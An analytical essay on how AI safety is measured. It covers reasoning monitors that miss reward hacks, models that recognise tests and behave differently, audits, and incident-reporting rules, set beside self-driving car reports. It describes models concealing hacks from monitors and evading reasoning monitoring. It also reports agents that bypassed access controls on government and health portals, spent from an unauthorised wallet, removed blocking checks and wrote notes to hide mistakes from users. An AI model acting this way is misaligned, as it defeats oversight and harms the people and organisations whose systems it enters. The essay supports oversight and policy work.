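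Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, and that hacks increased in proportion to the signs of them. The model would have mentioned 89 hacks at the start and left out 11. By the end, it would have mentioned 80 of 126 and left out 46. Mentioned hacks would have fallen by about a tenth and unmentioned ones would have roughly quadrupled, while a monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a 61 per cent improvement.

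Google also had a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, but it is only one small run, and the effect on a full-sized model could be larger or smaller.

The pattern resembles the one at Network Rail, where units lost points for lost-time injuries and many of these injuries were probably recorded as less serious. In both cases, the penalty applied to recorded problems, and the records improved without any improvement in the problems themselves.

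But a manager who keeps an injury out of the log knowingly hides it, whereas Google's figures do not show that its model was trying to conceal anything. Training may simply have made certain words less likely. The remedies also differ. When Network Rail reminded its staff of the reporting rules, they began to classify more injuries correctly within months, but the model's behavior will persist until someone retrains it.

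Google could examine the solutions themselves, and a shortcut in a program stays in the code. Most safety auditors lack this advantage, because an unlogged injury such as a sprained wrist may leave no trace.

A model's written reasoning can also leave things out when nobody has penalised it. According to Exame, Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about test questions in 2025 and checked whether the models mentioned the hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. A monitor that relied on such mentions would have missed most of the cases in which a hint changed the answer.

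Google's policy is to avoid training models against the monitors that read their reasoning. This removes the most direct pressure on the reasoning, but *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists others. Reasoning can leak into the material that a grader sees, as it did at Google. Even without a leak, the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so training that changes the answer can also change the reasoning.

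The low scores for GPT-5.4 Thinking are also weak evidence about newer models. According to thezvi, when Gemini 4 Argon has a motive to get past a monitor that reads its reasoning, it often can, although it then does worse on hard tasks. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that this model evades such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

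### Recognising the test

A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure this by counting how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that this rate was 1 to 2 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but reached 20.6 per cent in experimental models. Some models searched their files for the program that would grade them.

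A year later the rates were much higher, at least on one test. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) studied six models that can carry out long tasks for a user. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of trials, depending on the model. In comparable real work with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, it did so in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of cases.

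A result of zero failures shows less when the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, but in 83.7 per cent of them it writes that it is being tested. For the other 163 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 163, or about 1.8 per cent, which is six times the bound for all 1,000. Most real use resembles those 163 trials. A model can also recognise a test without writing so, in which case fewer than 163 of the trials resemble real use.

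Some evidence suggests that recognising a test makes models behave better. Hobbhahn reported that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they added it. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro exploits a flaw in a task depends partly on what it believes about oversight and the grader's capability.

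A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 illustrates more clearly how this could produce a low score. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave the model tasks that each contained a tempting way to cheat. It cheated about 0 per cent of the time on nearly all of them, and about 10 per cent on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated about 30 per cent of the time.

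On one task where Fable 5.2 did cheat, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 did exploit a weak grader on an ordinary programming task. Overall, it seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

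If that is right, the near-zero scores came largely from skill at spotting traps. But peralice did the work in a couple of days, tried the extra line on only one task, and describes the findings as very tentative.

Hsu and Arnesen found the opposite effect. Their test measured whether a model respects warnings it comes across during a task. All six models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in real use. This seems to be because many models misidentified the test's purpose. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect the warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, perhaps because they treated the warning as a trick.

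On their own, these percentages could reflect differences in difficulty between cases, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

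The two results are compatible. A scenario about blackmail makes its purpose obvious, so a model that recognises the test can also identify the right answer. A warning in the middle of a programming task is more ambiguous. Recognition can make a failure rate too low or too high, so a reader can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin. The scores in Hsu and Arnesen's test were still useful for comparing models, since models that did better in it also tended to do better in real use, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*.

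### Checks on a rate of zero

Audits that developers keep separate from training are the remedy with the best evidence. Anthropic's audit found a difference that its original test had missed. OpenAI uses AI agents as auditors. The agents keep changing a task until a model misbehaves, and they have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

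An audit of this kind shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens, because the auditor looks for the worst case. OpenAI turns some of the findings into fixed tests, which help it compare models, but developers can also train towards those tests. An audit stays independent only while nobody uses its results to choose the next training method.

More realistic tests are promising. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes replaying real conversations, with identifying details removed, and having an unreleased model write the next reply. The method is meant to avoid unrepresentative prompts and make tests harder for the model to recognise. OpenAI reports that it has already revealed blind spots in the company's older tests and influenced release decisions.

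The simulation method works less well when a model uses software tools, because another AI model has to imitate the tools' responses, and inconsistencies can reveal the simulation. A participant in an online discussion of the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating*, wrote that without imitated tools, models mention tests less often in the simulation than in real use. Tool errors seem to make models suspicious even when the work is real. This is reassuring about ordinary chats, but many of the most worrying failures involve tools.

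Outside testers have no stake in a good score, and they find problems. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that agents based on Google's model repeatedly overstepped their limits in a test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs. Testers also need enough access to check a developer's published failure rates. OpenAI temporarily required the UK AI Security Institute to use only OpenAI's models to process full reasoning records, and the institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

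In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to some of its internal resources. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material but not findings that are merely unfavourable. In thezvi's view, the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. It is too early to tell whether it makes the published figures more reliable.

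Publishing trial counts would be the easiest remedy. Nobody has shown that it makes models safer or developers more careful, but readers can't calculate the bound without the counts. A useful system card entry would give the number of different prompts, the number of trials and failures, the share of known failures that the grader caught, and how often the model mentioned a test. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes something similar for monitors that read a model's reasoning. It names five conditions that such monitoring depends on and gives an indicator for each, so developers can see where the monitoring first broke down.

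## Counting incidents involving AI systems

Incident counts describe what happened on real roads and computer networks, whereas test results come from trials that a developer arranged. But an event is counted only if someone notices it, decides that it meets the definition and reports it. Governments have collected such reports on self-driving cars for more than a decade but have barely started collecting them for general AI models.

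### Disengagements in California

For over ten years, companies testing self-driving cars on California's public roads had to send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a yearly report of their "disengagements". A disengagement happens when the car leaves autonomous mode because its technology has failed, or when safe operation "requires that the autonomous vehicle test driver disengage the autonomous mode", according to the definition quoted in *Developing IncidentUI* (2023).

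The second half of the definition leaves room for judgement. Suppose a test driver sees a cyclist wobble and takes the wheel. One company might report this because the driver acted for safety. Another might replay the moment in a simulator, find that the car would have passed the cyclist safely, and decide that safety did not require the driver to step in.

Companies and the regulator read California's disengagement rule differently. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the self-driving company Waymo wrote that the state's term covers only "certain safety-relevant disengagements". The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) described the same rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. If 95 of every 100 takeovers are precautionary, a company using the narrow reading will report one-twentieth of the rate it would report under the broad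 reading.

The table gives some published rates. The figures for the best company come from *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), and those for named companies from *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021).

| Company | Period | Disengagements per million miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best that year | 2016 | 195 | 5,100 |
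| Best that year | 2019 | 76 | 13,200 |
| Waymo and Cruise, each | December 2017 to November 2019 | About 100 | About 10,000 |
| Pony AI | Same | About 200 | About 5,000 |
| Zoox | Same | About 600 | About 1,700 |

*Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* (2023) found a far wider range across all companies, from one driver takeover every 5,000 miles to three per mile, a 15,000-fold difference. Some of this must reflect real differences between the cars, since an early prototype needs more help than a mature car, but the reports do not show how much.

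The best disengagement rate improved, but the industry's rate of reported accidents tripled between 2017 and 2018, to 49 per million miles. The two figures cover different companies and years, and cars that move from quiet suburbs to city centres will have more accidents even if their software gets better. Still, a reader who followed only the best disengagement rate would have missed the increase in accidents.

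Testing on easy routes can also improve the figure. Suppose a company's cars disengage once in 20,000 miles on motorways and once in 1,000 miles in cities. If it splits 100,000 test miles equally between the two, it will have about 52 disengagements, or one every 1,900 miles. If it drives 90,000 of those miles on motorways, it will have about 14 or 15, or one every 6,900 miles, with the same cars.

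In California, companies reported each car's monthly mileage, though this didn't show how difficult the miles were. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) therefore overstates the problem for California when it says the reports don't show whether five disengagements happened in 10 miles or 10,000.

The causes of disengagements are also hard to compare. According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), the DMV set no standard categories, so researchers created their own. In months when cars disengaged themselves more often, test drivers also took over more often. Researchers have linked this to how much the drivers trusted the cars, so the number of disengagements may depend partly on that trust. A company could lower the number by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over. Nuclear operators worried about the same incentive with manual scrams.

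### What California counts instead

In April 2026 the DMV adopted rules that drop disengagement reports because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies will instead report system failures, meaning malfunctions that stop the system from reliably doing its share of the driving and lead the test driver to take over. They must also report hard braking and vehicles that get stuck, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The DMV also announced wider collision reporting and a requirement for data on miles travelled.

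Companies had lobbied for the new measure, arguing that the old one would make them report too many routine events. They had an interest in a lower count, but independent researchers had also found problems with the old figures.

The change removes one bad incentive, because a driver who takes over out of caution no longer adds to the count. It also means companies must decide what counts as a system failure. If every sensor works but the software misjudges a cyclist, one engineer might call this a failure and another might call it a limitation of the design. Hard braking leaves less room for dispute because the car records it. An auditor could compare the two measures and question a company that reports frequent hard braking but hardly any system failures.

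### The federal crash-reporting order

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. Its order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human keeps watch. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash began, so a company can't leave one out on the grounds that the system handed control to the driver a second before impact.

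NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, shortened the list of reportable crashes. Makers of cars with driver assistance no longer have to report a crash in which the car needs a tow truck but nobody goes to hospital, no airbag deploys and no pedestrian or cyclist is hit. A crash that requires a tow is still reportable if the car has an automated driving system.

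The order also introduced a $1,000 damage threshold for reporting minor crashes of automated vehicles. The threshold has exceptions, although the Automotive Service Association's *Federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles* (2025) presented it as an end to reports below that amount. For example, a company must still report a crash that causes $600 of damage if its robotaxi rolled into a parked car, because the robotaxi struck something, but not if another driver bumped into the robotaxi from behind. Crashes of the second kind provide less information about the robotaxi's driving, though a cluster of them might show that it brakes too suddenly.

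Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, up from one day under the previous order, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Once one company has reported a crash, the others no longer have to report it, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). This second change loses little information but lowers the number of reports.

A fall in reports after June 2025 is therefore weak evidence of safer cars. NHTSA keeps the data from earlier versions of the order in a separate archive. To compare the two periods, an analyst would first have to remove duplicates and the older crashes that the new rules would not cover.

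### What California requires AI developers to report

California's law on frontier AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their safety frameworks must address "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

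The law has a separate definition for incidents that developers must report, and most of it sits lower. A "critical safety incident" is any of these:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
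- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

One injury can therefore be enough for an event to count, and an event can meet the last item without causing harm. Property damage, however, counts only at the catastrophic level. The table applies the definition to imaginary events.

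| Event | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|
| A model escapes its developer's control and causes an accident that breaks one person's arm | Yes |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, but nobody is hurt | No |
| An unsupervised agent steals $900 million | No, unless another item applies |
| An unsupervised agent steals $2 billion | Yes |
| An agent breaks into a hospital's records and hurts nobody | Probably not |
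| A model secretly disables its monitoring during ordinary work | Only if this materially increases catastrophic risk |

The law's chapter on whistleblowers defines the same term differently, counting stolen weights if they lead to any loss of property. The legislature could therefore have written a broader rule for companies, but it doesn't explain in the text why it used two definitions.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue can be fined for failing to report, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of their yearly revenue. NHTSA can seek up to about $139 million for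 a related series of violations of its crash order.

The public can't see the reports, even through records requests, and companies' trade secrets may be blacked out in the copies that legislators receive (CalMatters, 2025). The state's first yearly summary, with the companies' names removed, is due on 1 January 2027. If it lists no incidents, that could mean that nothing serious happened, that developers missed it, or that the definition of an incident excluded it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

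### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act uses the same four-part definition. Its amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. This period starts when a developer concludes that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe so, which makes it harder to delay reporting with a long investigation. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. BillTrack50's summary lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

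The European Union's AI Act defines incidents more broadly. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets deadlines of two to 15 days for the first report. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

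| Rules | In force in December 2026? | Lowest level of harm that triggers a report | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | One injury, after loss of control or misuse of the weights | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | $1 million per violation |
| New York | No, from January 2027 | Same | 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU | Yes | Serious harm to one person, to property or to the environment | 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

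The theft of $900 million would probably count as an incident under European rules. It is less clear how far those rules apply when the model is unreleased and the damage happens outside Europe, as in several of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in 2026.

### OpenAI's 19 cases

In early September 2026, less than two months after the Hugging Face break-in became public, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports about 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI had known about the episode. The company said it had not disclosed the takeover because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents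 after Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI then set up a disclosure page and published six more cases. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, any employee can propose a case under the new framework, but technical staff decide whether to publish it. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that the company gives priority to new kinds of misbehaviour and to changes in known ones. This is a sensible way to choose cases that other developers can learn from, but it means the number of cases can't show how often misbehaviour occurs. If agents misuse a password in the same way 50 times, OpenAI might publish one report. The company warns readers not to infer from the reports how often its models misbehave.

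By 16 October the page listed 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the newest four. One agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". All four incidents happened in June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September.

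Probably few of the 19 met California's definition. Nobody is known to have been injured, and the losses were far below $1 billion. Some agents tried to hide things. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, copies of the model wrote notes telling themselves to conceal mistakes from users. But the law counts deception only if it is directed at the developer and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in is a stronger candidate because the agents bypassed OpenAI's internal controls.

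The public list of incidents was incomplete. Știrile ProTV's *53 de imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT, divulgate de agenții OpenAI*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, says that OpenAI had identified about two dozen incidents by mid-September, and that the number kept growing as staff searched old logs, which they expected to take months.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to find figures on medicine spending for an internal test. The agent saw aggregate figures and internal file names, but no patient records.

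OpenAI noticed the intrusion in August. It told Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the event, in an email to a general-purpose address. The company said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Associated Press' *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reports that the government was not confident it understood what the agent had done until a technical briefing 12 days after the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an inquiry that would consider criminal charges.

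Australia's security agencies had not detected the intrusion. If OpenAI had not searched its logs, or had not disclosed what it found, the government might never have known. Reporting deadlines that run from discovery don't solve this problem, because they never start for a developer that doesn't look for incidents.

### Why the developer that reports more can look worse

Suppose laboratory A's agents cause 30 incidents in a year. The laboratory searches its logs thoroughly, finds 24 of the incidents and publishes them all. Laboratory B's agents cause 60, but it searches few of its logs, finds only three incidents and publishes none because it judges them too minor. A customer who compares the published counts of 24 and zero will choose laboratory B, although its agents caused twice as many incidents. Injury logs can mislead a client in the same way.

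OpenAI's large number may still reflect real weaknesses. Some of its agents had access to the live internet during training and testing, a practice the company has since stopped. A developer that had kept its agents offline would have had fewer incidents of this kind. Other developers have also disclosed such incidents. Mint's *‘Jailbreak-like...’: AI's ‘unexpected’ behaviour mounts concerns* reports that Anthropic said in July that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* reports that Google and Meta have disclosed agents that entered outside systems without permission.

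OpenAI's next figures will also be hard to interpret. The company has extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation traffic, which should raise the number of incidents it finds, but it has also cut off internet access, which should lower the number that happen.

A few more figures would make the counts easier to judge:

- how many tasks the agents carried out
- what share of the logs staff searched
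- how long each incident went unnoticed
- how many incidents outsiders found first

The last two are particularly useful because a developer can't improve them by searching less for incidents. If it stops searching, outsiders will find a larger share of the known incidents, as they did with the wiki.

### Protecting the people who report

Aviation deals with the fear of reporting by letting people report to a body other than the regulator that can punish them. US pilots and air traffic controllers can send reports to a scheme run by NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator, the FAA, will generally not suspend a pilot's licence for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days and has not broken the rules in the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

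The US nuclear industry protects workers' jobs more than companies' reputations. A plant's owner is not allowed to punish workers for raising safety concerns, and workers can go directly to the NRC. The owner must tell the NRC about significant events within hours, and the NRC publishes most of these reports. Companies also get some protection, because the NRC is now more lenient about White findings that plants identify on their own.

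California's AI law forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a problem in other work may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that outside companies hired to test models get no protection from retaliation. California also keeps the whole report from the public, whereas NASA publishes what happened but hides who reported it.

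The main objection to protection is that it lets people and companies escape the consequences of serious failures. Southwest Airlines is the best-known example. In March 2007 it told the FAA that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It disclosed this under a programme that spares airlines from fines for violations they report themselves, but requires them to stop the violation at once. Instead, with an FAA supervisor's knowledge, Southwest flew the aircraft on more than 1,400 further flights before inspecting them and finding cracks in six. The case became public because FAA inspectors complained to Congress, and the airline eventually paid $7.5 million.

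The failure at Southwest came from protecting a company that had not met the conditions for protection. It supports checking that a disclosed problem has been fixed, but it is a weak argument against protecting honest reports. OpenAI told Australia about an intrusion that Australia had missed, and now faces an inquiry into possible crimes. If protection were taken away, another developer might conclude from this case that it is safer to say nothing.

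Much of Albanese's anger was about the delay and the use of a general-purpose email address, not the disclosure itself. A rule like the FAA's could have addressed both problems by offering leniency to developers that contact the right authority within ten days of discovering an incident. OpenAI's email of 10 September would have been too late unless the company had discovered the intrusion on 31 August.
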